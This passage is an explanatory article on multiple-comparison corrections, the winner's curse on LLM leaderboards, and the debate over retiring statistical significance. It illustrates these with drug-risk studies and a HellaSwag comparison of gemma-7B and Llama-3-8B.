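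Correcting each model separately protects a reader who plans to use one of the models, because strong effects in another model cannot raise its p-value limit. But it doesn't guarantee a false discovery rate of at most 5 percent across the four lists combined. If all the null hypotheses were true and the tests were independent, each list would have a 5 percent chance of containing a false discovery, and the chance that at least one of the four contained one would be about 19 percent.

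The right choice depends on the claim. The family should contain the tests that support that claim, and an analyst who makes claims at two levels can report both corrections.

### When developers test models in private

BH corrects only for the tests an analyst includes. A researcher who runs 20 independent tests of true null hypotheses and reports only the smallest p-value appears to have run one test, with a limit of 0.05. The smallest p-value will fall below that limit 64 percent of the time.

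On a leaderboard, a model's developer may have run the missing tests. A developer can score many variants of a model privately and submit only the best. Meta did this with 27 variants of Llama 4 before one release, according to work that Yang and Chen (2026) cite in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*

Outsiders rarely know how many variants a developer tried, so Yang and Chen calculate how many a published lead could withstand. Their null hypothesis is that none of the developer's variants is truly better than a given rival. The chance of a false claim is highest when all k variants are exactly as good as the rival. The probability that the best one leads by more than x is then the average, over G, of

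1 − Φ((x − G)/√(1 − ρ))ᵏ

Scores here have a variance of 1, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between the variants' scores. G is the noise that all the variants' leads share, partly because they all face the same rival. For a given G, the term with the power k is the probability that every variant's lead stays below x. If the variants are nearly identical, ρ is close to 1 and extra tries hardly matter.

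In their scenarios, trying 27 related variants raises the lead a developer needs as much as 5 to 19 independent tries would, from 1.64 standard errors for a single one-sided test to about 2.3 to 2.8.

Yang and Chen applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard, where 395 models make 394 pairs of neighbors. In 391 of the pairs, the higher model's lead was not significant even without allowing for hidden variants. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. BH would have rejected none of the 394, since the smallest p-value, about 0.0006, is above the first limit of 0.00013. Sampling error alone prevents a confident claim about most neighbors, so hidden variants matter only for the few clear leads.

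The first-place model's lead of 2.61 standard errors would withstand up to 17 variants if the correlation between each pair was at least 0.56. It would withstand 27 only if the correlation was at least 0.69, or 0.85 once Yang and Chen allow for error in their other estimates. The third-place model's lead of 1.81 standard errors would not withstand even three variants. On a later version of the leaderboard, a lead of 3.01 standard errors passed every check with 27 variants.

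The correlation is hard to guess. In one family of fine-tuned models, it was 0.90 across individual answers but only 0.46 for the average score that would determine the ranking. That average gave equal weight to a large test and a small one, and the small test, on which the models were less alike, produced 91 percent of the variance. When Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects of the large test instead of single questions, the correlation rose to 0.92. Their method also assumes that the developer fixed the set of variants in advance, so it does not cover a developer who builds new variants in response to benchmark scores.

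### The winner's curse in published scores

Choosing the highest of many scores creates a bias even when every model is public. The top model usually ranks first through both ability and luck, so its score tends to overstate its ability. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. BH does not correct it, because the procedure only affects which differences are reported and leaves the scores unchanged.

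Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the size of the bias by resampling. They draw a random set of tasks from a benchmark, rank the models on it, and record how far the new winner's score exceeds the same model's score on the full benchmark. They average this excess over 5,000 draws. Each draw has m tasks, fewer than the benchmark's N, so that noise outweighs the small gaps between the models' original scores, since those gaps may themselves be due to luck. They then multiply the average by √(m/N), because smaller draws exaggerate the bias.

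Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated overstatement of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and exceeded one point on seven of them. The largest was on an instruction-following test with only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark with 500 tasks, two of the 173 systems in a February 2026 snapshot tied for first place. Correcting for the overstatement lowers their score from 79.2 to 78.3 percent. The top score had risen 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than this 0.9-point correction.

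Xu and colleagues checked the method by ranking models on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring them on the other half. The average error in the winner's score was 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after. The method can overcorrect when the models' true scores differ by amounts similar to the noise.

They also group models whose ranks they cannot separate, and the size of each group depends on a threshold too. They use intervals that contain 80 percent of each model's resampled ranks, which puts 13 systems in the top tier on SWE-bench Verified. With 99 percent intervals, the top tier grows to 29. Like BH, the method uses only the models on the leaderboard, so it cannot account for variants that a developer tested and discarded.

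### The case for no adjustment

Some researchers reject these corrections altogether. The best-known statement of this position is Rothman's *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990). Rothman was the first editor of the journal *Epidemiology* and, according to *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020), remains one of the field's most influential authors. Rothman's practical objection is that corrections reduce false positives but also make researchers miss real associations. Rothman objected more deeply to the "universal null hypothesis", the idea that chance is the first explanation to consider for whatever researchers observe, and argued that it undermines empirical science, which assumes that nature follows regular laws.

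*What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, an article in the *BMJ*, argues that the interpretation of a finding should not depend on how many other tests someone ran. It recommends that researchers describe which tests they performed and why. CacheScope's borderline results support this objection. The nine prompts split eight to one regardless of which other tests are in the family, yet the procedure counts the result as a discovery among 77 tests and not among 53.

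Bonferroni limits the chance of any false positive even when some null hypotheses are false, so it supports a statement about each hypothesis separately. Andrew Frane makes this point in reply to the claim that corrections matter only if every null hypothesis is true. Much of the complaint that corrections miss real effects doesn't apply to BH. In CacheScope's exploratory family, where most differences were clear, BH removed only one of 62 nominally significant results.

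The objection to treating chance as the first explanation is weaker for model comparisons than for the study of natural laws. Two variants of one model, or two adjacent models in a ranking of 395, may barely differ, so chance is a reasonable explanation for the gap between them. In Yang and Chen's audit, chance could easily have produced 391 of the 394 gaps.

A drawback, though, is that the corrected verdict on a result depends on which other tests are in its family. Reporting the uncorrected p-value as well lets a reader assess the result by itself or correct it as part of a different family.

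### Pooling estimates in place of correcting p-values

In *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (2009; journal version 2012), Gelman, Hill and Yajima also reject standard corrections, but they adjust for multiplicity with a multilevel model. The model estimates all the effects together and assumes that they come from a common distribution. Gelman, Hill and Yajima doubt that any effect is exactly zero, and worry more about getting an effect's sign or size wrong.

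Their main example is a program for premature and low-birth-weight infants at eight sites. Tested separately, the program had a significant effect on test scores at seven sites. Bonferroni leaves five and BH leaves six. These corrections change the width of the intervals or the p-value limits, but not the estimates. A multilevel model instead moves each site's estimate toward the average for all sites:

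pooled estimate = average + w × (observed effect − average)

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effects and s is the standard error of the site's estimate. Noisy estimates move furthest toward the average. Suppose ten changes to a prompt improve a model's score by 2 points on average, their true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, and each estimate has a standard error of 2. Then w is 0.2, and an observed gain of 7 points becomes a pooled estimate of 3. With a standard error of 0.5, w would be 0.8 and the pooled estimate would be 6.

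Pooling also makes comparisons between the effects more conservative. If τ and the average are known and the standard errors are equal, the difference between two pooled estimates, divided by its standard error, is √w times the same ratio for the unpooled estimates. With w at 0.2, the 95 percent interval excludes zero only when the observed difference is more than about 4.4 standard errors from zero, instead of the usual 1.96. With w at 0.8, the threshold is about 2.2. The less the true effects vary, the larger the observed difference must be. Pooling also pulls extreme estimates toward the average, which helps with the winner's curse.

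Gelman and colleagues acknowledge that this approach relies more heavily on the statistical model. If one prompt change really is exceptional, a model that assumes a normal distribution of effects may shrink its estimated effect too far. They also accept that FDR methods may suit genetics, where researchers look for a few real effects among thousands that are nearly zero.

The argument applies only if the model pools the effects being compared. *Generics in science communication* (2026), a study of how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret general claims, cites it as a reason to make no correction. Its models pool across participants and across the scientific conclusions they read. But a standard mixed model of this kind does not pool the differences between groups such as laypeople and scientists, so testing those differences would still raise the problem of multiple comparisons.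 The study's other reason is that the analyses were preregistered, which limits the freedom to choose tests afterwards but does not reduce the number of tests.

### Benjamini on selective inference

Yoav Benjamini, who introduced BH with Hochberg, gave a broader reason for correction in *Selective Inference* (Benjamini, 2020). Selective inference means drawing statistical conclusions about findings that the researcher singled out because the data made them look interesting. *Paper of the Month* (Schifano, 2021) describes Benjamini as one of several statisticians who defended the p-value when critics blamed it for results that other researchers could not replicate. He thought selective inference was more likely to be the problem. According to the abstract for his talk at Oxford's Big Data Institute, drawing conclusions about a few promising results without adjusting for the selection is a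 major source of failed replications, and many important areas of science ignore it.

Selection can happen before anyone calculates a p-value. Researchers may try several analyses, drop outliers, stop collecting data at a convenient moment or choose a hypothesis after seeing the results. Each choice adds possible comparisons that never appear in a table. Selection also distorts estimates and intervals, through the winner's curse.

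This answers Rothman only in part. If a study reports every comparison, readers can allow for the number of tests themselves, and the *BMJ* article's advice to describe all the tests serves the same purpose. Leaving the results unadjusted fails when readers see only the best ones. A multilevel model fitted only to those results fails too, because it pools their scores toward an average that is already too high.

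Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboard operators ask developers for the number of variants they tested and a record showing that they fixed the set of variants before receiving any benchmark feedback. If developers disclosed every variant's scores, an analyst could correct for all of them together. The alternative is to choose the best variant on one set of questions and score it on another, which removes the bias from that choice even if nobody knows how many variants there were.

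## Two studies of one drug risk: the argument over retiring statistical significance

Every correction described so far ends by comparing a p-value with a limit. Some statisticians object to that last step, whatever the limit is. In a March 2019 comment in *Nature*, Valentin Amrhein, Sander Greenland and Blake McShane called for an end to binary significance testing, which sorts results into significant and non-significant.

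Their example concerns anti-inflammatory drugs and atrial fibrillation, the most common disturbance of heart rhythm. One group of researchers got a non-significant result and concluded that the drugs were not associated with the disorder. They wrote that this stood in contrast to an earlier study, which had found a significant association:

| Study | Risk ratio | 95 percent interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
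| Earlier | 1.2 | 1.09 to 1.33 | 0.0003 |
| Later | 1.2 | 0.97 to 1.48 | 0.091 |

A risk ratio of 1.2 means that the disorder was 20 percent more common among patients who took the drugs. The two studies found the same ratio and differ only in precision, with the later study's interval containing all of the earlier one. Averaging them, with more weight on the more precise study, gives a ratio of 1.2 with an interval from 1.10 to 1.31. The p-value falls from 0.0003 in the earlier study to about 0.00007 in the combined result, so the later study strengthens the finding it seemed to contradict.

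Schmidt and Rothman had objected to a similar reading five years earlier in a letter, *Mistaken inference caused by reliance on and misinterpretation of a significance test* (2014). (Rothman is the epidemiologist who rejected corrections for multiple comparisons.) The letter criticized a Taiwanese study of 7,280 patients by Chao and colleagues, *The association between the use of non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs and atrial fibrillation* (2012). The study concluded that one class of these drugs, selective COX-2 inhibitors, was "not significantly related" to atrial fibrillation except in patients with chronic kidney or lung disease.

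A single study can produce the same apparent conflict. Schmidt, Christiansen and colleagues, in *Non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug use and risk of atrial fibrillation or flutter* (2011), compared 32,602 Danish patients with 325,918 people of the same age and sex. Among new users of each drug, the adjusted ratio was 1.43 for ibuprofen (interval 1.28 to 1.59) and 1.44 for naproxen (interval 0.97 to 2.12). Only the ibuprofen result is significant, but these numbers don't show that naproxen is safer. Schmidt and colleagues described the results for individual drugs as similar.

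Neither a p-value nor a confidence interval shows whether the drugs cause atrial fibrillation. Inflammation may lead people to take the drugs and also raise their risk of atrial fibrillation, and Schmidt and colleagues could not rule this out.

### Reading non-significance as no effect

The comment pooled surveys of 791 articles in five journals and found that 51 percent wrongly took a non-significant result to mean no effect. More recent figures for psychology are higher. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) examined 599 articles from ten journals that discussed a non-significant result. They estimate that 76 to 85 percent of such articles misread it as no effect, and that only 4 to 8 percent mention that the study may have missed a real effect.

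Part of the increase comes from how Murphy and colleagues counted. They treated softer wording, such as "the groups were similar", as an error. When an article discussed several non-significant results, they picked the statement that best showed how its authors understood them, and that statement was often incorrect. If only explicit claims that there is no effect in the population count as errors, the estimate is 54 to 62 percent. Earlier surveys they cite found 38, 63 and 72 percent. The 72 percent figure comes from *Quantifying Support for the Null Hypothesis in Psychology*, which covered 137 non-significant findings that researchers had mentioned in their abstracts.

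Researchers can correct this mistake without giving up thresholds. Tomek, Eisner and colleagues promote equivalence testing, in which researchers first decide the smallest effect that would matter. They then test the hypothesis that the effect is at least that large in one direction, and do the same for the other direction. If they reject both hypotheses, they conclude that the effect is negligible. At α = 0.05, this amounts to checking that a 90 percent interval lies inside the chosen limits. If a 10 percent change in risk is the smallest that matters, the later drug study cannot support a claim of no effect, because its 90 percent interval runs from about 1.0 to 1.43, far beyond the upper limit of 1.10. Few researchers are ready to run such a test. None of the 599 psychology articles specified the smallest effect of interest.

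But a significance verdict can mislead even a reader who knows what it means. Suppose the true ratio is either 1.2, as the earlier study found, or 1. A study as imprecise as the later one would miss significance 95 percent of the time if the ratio were 1, and 61 percent of the time if it were 1.2. The verdict "non-significant" alone therefore slightly favors no effect, by about 1.6 to 1. But the later study's estimate was 1.2, and its data favor a true ratio of 1.2 over 1 by about 4 to 1. This reversal counts against using a threshold to summarize evidence, and better training would not fix it.

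The loss is smaller in a study with high power. If a trial has a 90 percent chance of detecting the effect its designers planned for, a non-significant result is 9.5 times as likely if the drug has no effect as if it has the planned effect.

### Comparing one verdict with another

The researchers in the comment's example also compared verdicts when they should have compared estimates. Schmidt and colleagues mention a British study that shows why this goes wrong when the estimates are not identical. Current use of the older drugs had a ratio of 1.44 for chronic atrial fibrillation, with an interval from 1.08 to 1.91, and 1.18 for the kind that comes and goes, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.66. One result is significant and the other is not. To find out whether the drugs affect the two kinds differently, an analyst has to test the difference:

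z = (b₁ − b₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)

Here b₁ and b₂ are the logarithms of the two ratios, and s₁ and s₂ are their standard errors. If the estimates are independent, z is 0.89 and the p-value is 0.37, which is very weak evidence that the effects differ.

*How confidence intervals become confusion intervals* (McCormack, Vandermeer and Allan, 2013) describes three medical controversies in which researchers looked at very similar data and reached opposite conclusions in this way. The controversies were about a drug's possible benefit, a comparison between new drugs, and a possible harm. The equivalent mistake on a leaderboard would be to call one model better than another because only the first has a significant lead over some baseline.

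This argument is about the misuse of thresholds. Anyone who directly tests the difference between the two studies avoids the error and can still apply a threshold to the result. But the error is harder to spot when studies publish only whether a result was significant, because readers have no estimates to compare.

### How a threshold exaggerates published effects

If journals publish only significant results, the published effects will be too large on average. At the later drug study's level of precision, a ratio had to be at least 1.24 to be significant. If the true ratio is 1.2, a study of that size can be significant only by overstating the risk. About 39 percent of such studies would be significant, and the average estimate among those would be about 1.33.

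This is the winner's curse again, and any filter that favors large estimates would cause it, even one without a fixed cut-off. If researchers published every result, a threshold would not exaggerate the published estimates. The argument is therefore a reason not to use significance to decide what to publish. It gives no reason to expect that retiring the word would end the filtering, and Benjamini's concern about selective inference would still apply.

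Gelman signed the comment but objected, in *Abandon / Retire Statistical Significance* (2019), to its statement that all values inside a confidence interval are reasonably compatible with the data. One published study found an eight-point difference in the sex ratio of children between more and less attractive parents, with an interval of roughly 2 to 14 points. Gelman considers even 1 or 2 points highly implausible, and thinks the result emerged because the researchers had many comparisons to choose from. Replacing the p-value with an interval does not help in such a case, because both come from the same selected comparison.

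### How much p-values vary between identical studies

A p-value can also change greatly when someone repeats a study exactly. In a study with 80 percent power, the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero, and the observed effect varies around it by about one standard error. Eight in ten replications will have p-values between 0.00005 and 0.13. If two teams run the same study, there is a 32 percent chance that only one gets a significant result. With the later drug study's power of 39 percent, the chance is 48 percent.

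The comment went further, saying it would not be very surprising for two perfect replications with 80 percent power to give a p-value below 0.01 in one and above 0.30 in the other. By the same arithmetic, this happens to about one pair in 22, so "not very surprising" understates how unusual it is. But Gelman warns that researchers often think they have 80 percent power when they don't, and such pairs can be more common when power is lower.

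Gelman sees this noise, more than the arbitrary position of the threshold, as the fundamental problem with statistical significance. It also affects Amrhein and colleagues' proposal that researchers write "P = 0.021" instead of "P < 0.05". Gelman calls that ridiculous over-precision for such an unstable number, and would prefer the estimate and its standard error. Those also change between replications, but readers can use the standard error to judge how much change to expect.

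### Where to draw the line

The comment also objects that 0.05 is arbitrary. It compares the difference between p-values of 0.03 and 0.06 to one coin toss. With a fair coin, the chance of four heads in a row is about 0.06, and the chance of five is about 0.03. One more head is little reason to change a conclusion from "no effect" to "effect".

Any threshold will separate some results that are nearly the same. That is a serious fault when the threshold is used to divide real effects from chance, but a mild one when someone needs a threshold to make a decision. By 2018, two large groups of researchers had given different answers to the remaining question of where to put the threshold.

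Daniel Benjamin and 71 co-authors proposed lowering the threshold for new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005, and calling results between the two suggestive. (Benjamin is an economist, not the Yoav Benjamini of the BH procedure.) Their argument rests on the share of discoveries that are false:

false share ≈ αφ / (αφ + (1 − β)(1 − φ))

φ is the proportion of tested null hypotheses that are true, and 1 − β is the power. According to Machete (2026), in *Statistical Significance Revisited*, Benjamin and colleagues put the odds in psychology at one real effect for every ten true null hypotheses. The formula then gives:

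| Threshold | Sample | Power | False share of discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | original | 80 percent | 38 percent |
| 0.005 | original | 50 percent | 9 percent |
| 0.005 | 70 percent larger | 80 percent | 6 percent |

The stricter threshold removes most of the false discoveries, but unless researchers collect more data, they miss 50 percent of real effects instead of 20 percent. The benefit depends heavily on φ. If half of the tested effects were real, only 6 percent of the discoveries at the 0.05 threshold would be false.

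Benjamin and colleagues also cited evidence from replications in psychology and experimental economics, where findings with p-values below 0.005 had replicated about twice as often as those between 0.005 and 0.05. Machete doubts that a lower threshold would double replication rates in general. With power unchanged, a tenfold cut in the threshold would double the share of true discoveries only if that share had started at four ninths. More fundamentally, Machete objects that nobody can measure φ, because that would require knowing which null hypotheses are true.

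The other group, Daniël Lakens and 87 co-authors, rejected any default. In *Justify Your Alpha* (2018) they argued that researchers should choose a threshold for each study and explain the choice. Machete shows how costs could determine it. Suppose that the test statistic is normally distributed with a variance of 1, and that its mean is 0 if there is no effect and δ if there is one. A false positive costs P₀ and a missed effect costs P₁. The cut-off with the lowest expected cost is then

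c = δ/2 + (1/δ) × ln[φP₀ / ((1 − φ)P₁)]

With δ at 2.8 and φ at one half, the formula gives these one-sided thresholds:

| Relative cost | Cut-off in standard errors | Threshold α |
|---|---|---|
| A false positive costs ten times as much | 2.22 | 0.013 |
| Both errors cost the same | 1.40 | 0.081 |
| A missed effect costs ten times as much | 0.58 | 0.28 |

A regulator who worries more about missing a drug's side effect than about raising a false alarm should therefore accept a threshold far above 0.05. By that standard, the later drug study would have been a reason for concern. Machete acknowledges that it is often impossible to say how much harm an error would do. The harm from wrongly concluding that the planet is warming, for example, depends on which of many decisions someone makes as a result.

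The charge of arbitrariness is therefore an objection to a single default threshold for every study, but it gives no reason to avoid a threshold that fits a particular decision. The *Nature* comment would drop the threshold even there, arguing that for choices in regulation, policy and business, weighing the costs, benefits and likelihoods of all the consequences is always better than relying on significance alone. That is correct in principle, but Machete's formula is a simple case of such weighing, and it produces a threshold.

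### From the 2016 statement to the call for retirement

The American Statistical Association (ASA) published a statement on p-values in 2016, edited by Ronald Wasserstein and Nicole Lazar. Its third principle is that nobody should base a scientific conclusion or a policy decision "only" on whether the p-value passes a threshold. Machete points out that the word "only" leaves room for thresholds as one consideration among several.

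Three years later, Wasserstein and Lazar took a stronger position with Allen Schirm. In *Moving to a World Beyond "p < 0.05"* (2019), an editorial introducing 43 papers in an ASA journal, they asked researchers to stop using the term "statistically significant". They wrote, in a passage quoted by The Scientist, that a declaration of significance "has today become meaningless", because the label does not show that an effect is real, probable or important. In an interview for Retraction Watch's *Time to say goodbye to "statistically significant" and embrace uncertainty, say statisticians* (2019), Lazar acknowledged that statisticians had made such appeals for decades, but thought the tone had changed because more people sensed that the usual practice wasn't working.

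*Abandon Statistical Significance*, by McShane and colleagues, proposes dropping the threshold and treating the p-value as a continuous measure, with no priority over other considerations. Researchers would weigh it together with earlier evidence, the plausibility of the mechanism, and real-world costs and benefits. McShane and colleagues thought Benjamin's lower threshold would not solve the problems with replication.

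The *Nature* comment appeared at the same time as the special issue and made the same case to a wider audience. More than 800 people signed it, according to *Down with dichotomous statistical significance* (2019), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors. Amrhein and colleagues asked people to stop using p-values to decide whether a result supports or refutes a hypothesis, but not to give them up entirely. They also proposed renaming confidence intervals "compatibility intervals".

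Journals were cautious. KQED's *The case against statistical significance in scientific research* reports that *Nature* said in an accompanying editorial that it was not seeking to change how it considers statistics when evaluating papers. Veronique Kiermer, executive editor of the PLOS journals, regretted the over-reliance on significance but thought change had to start with researchers, when they design studies and decide what to write up.

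### The case for keeping thresholds

John Ioannidis, whose 2005 paper had done much to publicize the problem of false research findings, defended thresholds in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2019. He argued that unless researchers commit to rules beforehand, those with a stake in the outcome can explain away almost any result, and bias would decide which results count. Amrhein, Gelman, Greenland and McShane replied in *Abandoning statistical significance is both sensible and practical* (2019) that they and Ioannidis agreed on a good deal, including the need to embrace uncertainty and avoid hyped claims.

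They agreed on more than the titles suggest. Machete reports that Ioannidis, in that year's special issue, discouraged the use of p-values in most studies and listed alternatives, including effect sizes, intervals, false discovery rate methods and stricter thresholds. The argument for fixing rules in advance is strong for a trial with one main outcome, where everyone knows beforehand what would count as success, but it gives little support to applying a 0.05 threshold to dozens of results that nobody planned to test. A threshold constrains researchers only if they also fix the outcome and the method of analysis in advance.

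The philosopher Deborah Mayo worries about accountability too. Mayo told NPR, in remarks that The Scientist quotes, that banning the word could free researchers from "being held accountable when they downplay negative results". Behind this is a theory of what makes evidence good. A claim passes a severe test if it agrees with the data and if the test would probably have produced a worse fit had the claim been false. Machete gives Mayo's measure:

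severity of claim C = probability of a worse fit with C, if C is false

By this measure, the non-significant result of the later drug study gives good grounds for ruling out a 50 percent increase in risk but poor grounds for ruling out a 10 percent one. If the true ratio were 1.5, the study would have produced an estimate above 1.2 about 98 percent of the time, so the claim that the ratio is below 1.5 has passed a severe test. For the claim that the ratio is below 1.1, the corresponding figure is only 21 percent.

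A careful defender of significance testing would therefore reject the conclusion that the drugs are not associated with the disorder, as the comment does. Severity is a matter of degree, and in simple cases like this one it gives much the same information as a set of confidence intervals at different levels. Mayo and the critics disagree about whether researchers must specify beforehand what outcome would count as failing the test.

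Machete argues that reporting p-values on a continuous scale merely hides the threshold, because anyone who then decides between two hypotheses must draw a line somewhere. Even a confidence interval requires a chosen level, such as 95 percent. This argument is convincing when someone has to decide, but less so when a researcher only reports what a study found. A researcher who writes "The ratio was 1.2, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.48" has used a conventional level but has not decided between hypotheses, and the reader may never need to.

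Julia Haaf, Alexander Ly and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, of the University of Amsterdam, accepted the case against the label "significant" in their 2019 letter to *Nature*, *Retire significance, but still test hypotheses*. But they thought researchers should establish that an effect exists before estimating its size, because otherwise they may interpret noise. Their concern is reasonable when "no effect" is a serious possibility, which it rarely is in a comparison of two unrelated models.

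*Defending the P-value* (2020) objects on practical grounds. It calls the advice to "quit categorizing" downright unhelpful and says that supporters of the advice give no good examples of how to report results. It applies the advice to a published trial comparing surgery with a less invasive way of replacing a heart valve in 950 patients. The main result can easily be reported without the word "significant". The less invasive method lowered the rate of the main outcome by 6.6 percentage points, with an interval from 2.5 to 10.8. But the trial's summary also says in one sentence that there were no significant differences in major vascular complications, new pacemakers or leaking valves. Without the category, the summary would have to give an estimate and an interval for each.

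That would make the summary longer, and a report on hundreds of comparisons would need tables instead of a sentence. It would also be more informative where readers are most likely to go wrong, because they can easily mistake a list of non-significant complications for a list of complications that the treatment does not affect.

The ASA's president, Karen Kafadar, appointed a task force in 2019, partly out of concern that readers would take the editorial for official policy. Its members included Yoav Benjamini and Bradley Efron. In its 2021 statement, the task force called p-values and significance tests, when researchers apply and interpret them properly, "important tools that should not be abandoned". It also said that thresholds help when a decision requires action, and that anyone who uses one should base it on the study's goals and the consequences of a wrong decision. This last position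 is close to that of Lakens and colleagues, and not very far from that of the critics, who also want decisions to depend on consequences.

Benjamini's name on the statement is unsurprising, because BH is itself a rule for setting a threshold. The objection that labeling results significant or not discards evidence also applies to BH's list of discoveries, though less to its adjusted p-values.

### Experiments on how readers judge evidence around 0.05

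The critics' case depends partly on how researchers react to p-values on either side of the threshold. If they treat 0.06 almost like 0.04, thresholds do little harm in practice. In 1963, Robert Rosenthal and John Gaito asked 19 psychology lecturers and graduate students how much confidence they would have in results with various p-values. Confidence dropped sharply just above 0.05, a pattern researchers now call the cliff effect. *Hypothesis testing and confidence interval Misinterpretations among Psychology researchers and students* reviews 32 studies on four subjects, including the cliff effect.

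McShane and David Gal (2016) tested researchers from medicine, psychology, economics and other fields. In one experiment, participants read about two groups of terminally ill cancer patients who had done different writing exercises. The first group lived for 8.2 months on average and the second for 7.5. Some participants saw a p-value of 0.01 and others saw 0.27. McShane and Gal then asked which group had lived longer on average. The question was only about the patients in the study, so the answer was the first group whatever the p-value. Most researchers who saw 0.01 answered correctly, but many of those who saw 0.27 said that there was no difference or that nobody could tell.

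Some of them may have answered the question they were used to, about patients in general, without noticing the wording. McShane and Gal therefore ran another experiment that asked for a prediction. In it, 52 percent of patients recovered on one drug and 44 percent on another, with a p-value of 0.025, 0.075, 0.125 or 0.175. Participants judged whether a new patient would be more likely to recover on the first drug. Without other information, the best guess is yes in all four cases, though with less confidence as the p-value rises. The share who said yes fell steeply between 0.025 and 0.075 and changed little after that, as you would expect if people were reacting to the threshold and not to the strength of the evidence.

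The effect was weaker when participants had to choose a drug, especially when the choice had personal consequences. Participants who had just said that the drugs were equally likely to work often still preferred the one with the higher recovery rate. This suggests that researchers can use non-significant evidence sensibly, and that the habit of giving a verdict makes this harder when they describe a study.

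Averages may exaggerate how common the cliff is among individuals. Jacques Poitevineau and Bruno Lecoutre (2001) asked 18 psychology researchers to rate their confidence at a range of p-values. Average confidence again dropped near 0.05, but only a minority gave all-or-nothing ratings, while the others' confidence declined gradually.

Jouni Helske and colleagues (2021) tested whether presenting results differently would help. They showed researchers with statistical training the results of an invented drug study, with p-values from 0.001 to 0.8, and asked how confident they were that the drug had an effect. The results appeared as text with a p-value, as an ordinary confidence interval, or as an interval drawn with fading color or a tapering shape, so that values far from the estimate looked less likely. Confidence dropped less around 0.05 with the graded intervals than with the text or the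 ordinary interval. An ordinary interval either includes zero or excludes it, so readers can use it as a significance test even if nobody mentions significance.

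## A half-point gap between two language models: exact p-values and graded evidence

Two standard tests can give p-values on opposite sides of 0.05 for the same result. HellaSwag is a multiple-choice benchmark in which a model picks the most plausible ending for a short passage. On its 10,042 questions, Google's gemma-7B scored 0.46 percentage points higher than Meta's Llama-3-8B. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* gives this gap a p-value of 0.049 under one version of McNemar's test and 0.054 under another.

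Only gemma-7B was right on 295 questions, and only Llama-3-8B was right on 249. The approximate test compares 46²/544, or 3.89, with a chi-square distribution, while the exact test treats the 544 disagreements as fair coin tosses. The p-values differ because the counts are whole numbers. The exact test includes the full probability of the observed split, while the approximation in effect includes about half of it. The other half, 0.005, is the whole difference between the two p-values.

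The paper's simulations give no strong reason to prefer either test. With 500 questions, both kept the false positive rate within about one percentage point of 5 percent, and the exact test had slightly lower median power, at 76 percent against 79. A change in one question could have moved either p-value across 0.05. If only gemma-7B had answered correctly on one question that only Llama-3-8B got right, the exact p-value would have been 0.044. The opposite change would have raised the approximate p-value to 0.059.

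### Bits of surprise and Bayes factors

One way to put p-values on a continuous scale is to convert them into bits of surprise:

bits = −log₂(p)

This is the number of heads in a row from a fair coin that would be equally surprising. The two p-values become 4.35 and 4.21 bits, which differ by about a seventh of a coin toss. Halving any p-value adds one bit. The usual threshold of 0.05 equals 4.32 bits, which would be an unlikely choice of cutoff on this scale.

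Bits contain the same information as the p-value and depend on the same assumptions. They don't show how far the result should change anyone's mind, because the calculation considers only the null hypothesis. A Bayes factor compares two hypotheses. *Not All Claims are Created Equal* (Sadeqi Azer, Khashabi and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the odds between them after seeing the data, divided by the odds before.

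To calculate a Bayes factor, an analyst must assume what results to expect if the null hypothesis is false. An upper bound avoids much of the disagreement about that. If the null hypothesis is true, p-values are evenly spread, with a density of 1. Suppose that if it is false, they have density ξ × t^(ξ−1) at the value t, for some ξ between 0 and 1, so that small p-values are more common. (The curve in the earlier example of a local false discovery rate, 0.25 × t^(−0.75), belongs to this family.) The Bayes factor against the null hypothesis is then ξ × p^(ξ−1). For p-values below about 0.37, it is largest when ξ = −1/ln p, where it equals

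maximum Bayes factor = 1 / (−e × p × ln p)

The last column below assumes that the null hypothesis had a 50 percent chance of being true before the test:

| p-value | Bits of surprise | Maximum Bayes factor against the null | Lowest probability that the null is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.054 | 4.21 | 2.3 | 30 percent |
| 0.049 | 4.35 | 2.5 | 29 percent |
| 0.005 | 7.64 | 13.9 | 7 percent |
| 0.001 | 9.97 | 53 | 2 percent |

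The two HellaSwag results are nearly the same on either scale, and both are weak evidence. The bound holds only for the assumed family of curves. Someone who had predicted a lead of exactly 0.46 points could claim a Bayes factor of about 7, but there is no sign that anyone made that prediction.

A Bayes factor can depend heavily on the assumed alternative. Sadeqi Azer and colleagues compare two question-answering systems that score 72.4 and 68.9 percent on 2,376 science questions. The one-sided p-value is 0.0037, and their Bayesian analysis gives a 99.6 percent probability that the higher-scoring system is truly better. Yet the Bayes factor favors a true gap of less than one point over a larger gap, by about 1.4 to 1. They assumed that each system's true accuracy was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. Under that assumption, most gaps would be tens of points wide, so an observed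 gap of 3.5 points favors near-equality.

Two models from different companies are unlikely to be exactly equal, and a reader may only want to know which is ahead. If every size of gap was equally plausible beforehand, there is about a 98 percent probability that gemma-7B is truly better on questions like these. A less generous assumption is that true gaps between similar models center on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The pooling formula of Gelman and colleagues then halves the estimated gap, and the probability drops to 92 percent.

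### How many questions the gap would need

The paper's main measure is the resolution ratio:

resolution ratio = questions in the benchmark / questions needed

As in its analysis of MMLU-Pro, the paper calculates how many questions are needed to detect a gap of the observed size with 80 percent power at α = 0.05. It uses a sample-size formula for McNemar's test, which accounts for both models answering the same questions. The HellaSwag pair would need 20,255 questions. The benchmark has 10,042, about half that number, and the paper calls the pair unresolved. If the true gap is exactly 0.46 points, a new set of the same size would give a p-value below 0.05 only about half the time.

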